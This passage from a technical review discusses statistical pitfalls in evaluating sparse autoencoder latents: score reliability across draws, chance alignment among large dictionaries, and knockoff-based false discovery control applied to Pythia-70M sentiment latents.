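Comparing a trained network with a randomized one requires reliable averages, but not reliable scores for single latents. The mean detection score was much more stable across the five draws, staying between 0.61 and 0.63, while the mean simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. With Chanin's formula, a gap between two networks scored on one draw each would have to exceed about 0.03 for detection and 0.94 for simulation. The second figure may be unusually high, because this experiment drew its examples from each latent's top 100 passages instead of the top ten. But researchers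 can average out a shift that affects all latents at once only by taking more draws, not by sampling more latents.

The similar scores of trained and randomized Pythia models came from fuzzing, the least reliable metric in this study, so the result should be treated with caution but not dismissed. In the experiments of van der Ben and colleagues, mean fuzzing scores were only 0.53 to 0.57, which left little signal for repeated runs to reproduce. Heap and colleagues used a different explaining model and scorer and got average scores of about 0.85, while their noise control fell to chance. Their version of fuzzing could evidently detect a large difference, but it might have missed one of a few hundredths.

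### The best of 70,000 latents

Many claims about SAEs concern a latent that someone searched for. With a large enough dictionary, such a search succeeds even if no latent has anything to do with the concept. Suppose a researcher has texts labeled as positive or negative, half of each, and 73,728 latents that fire at random on half of them. Each latent's expected accuracy is 0.5, but the best one will do better:

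| Labeled texts | Expected accuracy of the best latent |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 |

Testing the chosen latent on new texts reveals this kind of luck, because the latent's accuracy falls back to 0.5. SAEBench scores its probes on separate test texts, so such luck can't explain why frozen dictionaries do well on probing.

A latent's direction can also align with a concept by chance, and testing on new texts doesn't correct for that. If a concept has a direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, the closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it, over four times the typical value. Projecting activations onto that random direction gives a little real information about the concept, on old and new texts alike. Real activations vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, which makes closer alignments likely. Korznikov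 and colleagues suggest that such alignments could explain the frozen dictionaries' probing scores. Researchers can correct for this by running the same search on a random dictionary of equal size and comparing the best latents from each. For tests that intervene on latents, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* similarly proposes matched random latents as the baseline.

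### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

Finding all the latents related to a task means testing each one, and testing 32,768 unrelated latents at the 5% level would produce about 1,600 false positives. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied a statistical method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected latents. The method gives each latent a synthetic double, called a knockoff, and selects the latents that clearly outperform their knockoffs.

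Enkhbayar used an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, labeled as positive or negative. The procedure has five steps:

1. Keep the 512 latents with the highest average activation. Let $\mathbf{X}$ be the table of their centered activations, with one row per sentence, and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ their covariance matrix.
2. Create the knockoffs without looking at the labels:
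$$\tilde{\mathbf{X}} = \mathbf{X}(\mathbf{I} - \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{S}) + \mathbf{U}\mathbf{L}^\top, \qquad \mathbf{L}\mathbf{L}^\top = 2\mathbf{S} - \mathbf{S}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{S}$$
Here $\mathbf{U}$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and the diagonal matrix $\mathbf{S}$ controls how much each knockoff differs from its original. The knockoffs have the same covariances with one another as the originals do.
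3. Train one logistic regression to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unneeded coefficients to zero.
4. For each latent, compute $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's.
5. Select every latent with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies
$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1.$$

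The method works because a latent that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a value of −0.158 or lower. If the assumptions hold, on average at most about 13 of the 129 should be false discoveries.

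Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the 512 latents carry no information relevant to the task. This doesn't follow, because a latent can also miss the threshold if its effect is weak or if another latent carries the same information. The results suggest that somewhat more than 25% of the latents are relevant. Of the 512 values, 332 were positive and 180 were not. Irrelevant latents should be positive at most half the time, so probably no more than about 360 are irrelevant and at least 150 are relevant.

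"Relevant" here means that a latent helps predict the label when the other 511 are already known, not that Pythia learned the feature or uses it. A latent for "terrible" in a randomized network would also help predict that a review is negative, so it could pass too. Knockoffs protect against selecting latents by chance, so they complement a comparison with a randomized network but can't replace it.

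The guarantee also depends on the knockoffs having the right distribution. Enkhbayar's construction treats the latents as Gaussian, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. A Gaussian knockoff can match their averages and covariances without matching this shape, so an irrelevant latent may no longer be equally likely to score above or below its knockoff. The actual false discovery rate could then be above or below 10%. Keeping only the most active latents excludes over 98% of the dictionary, including most of the rare latents that researchers often care about, though it doesn't bias the selection toward the labels. The result also comes from one task and one random seed, and a new set of knockoffs could produce a somewhat different list.
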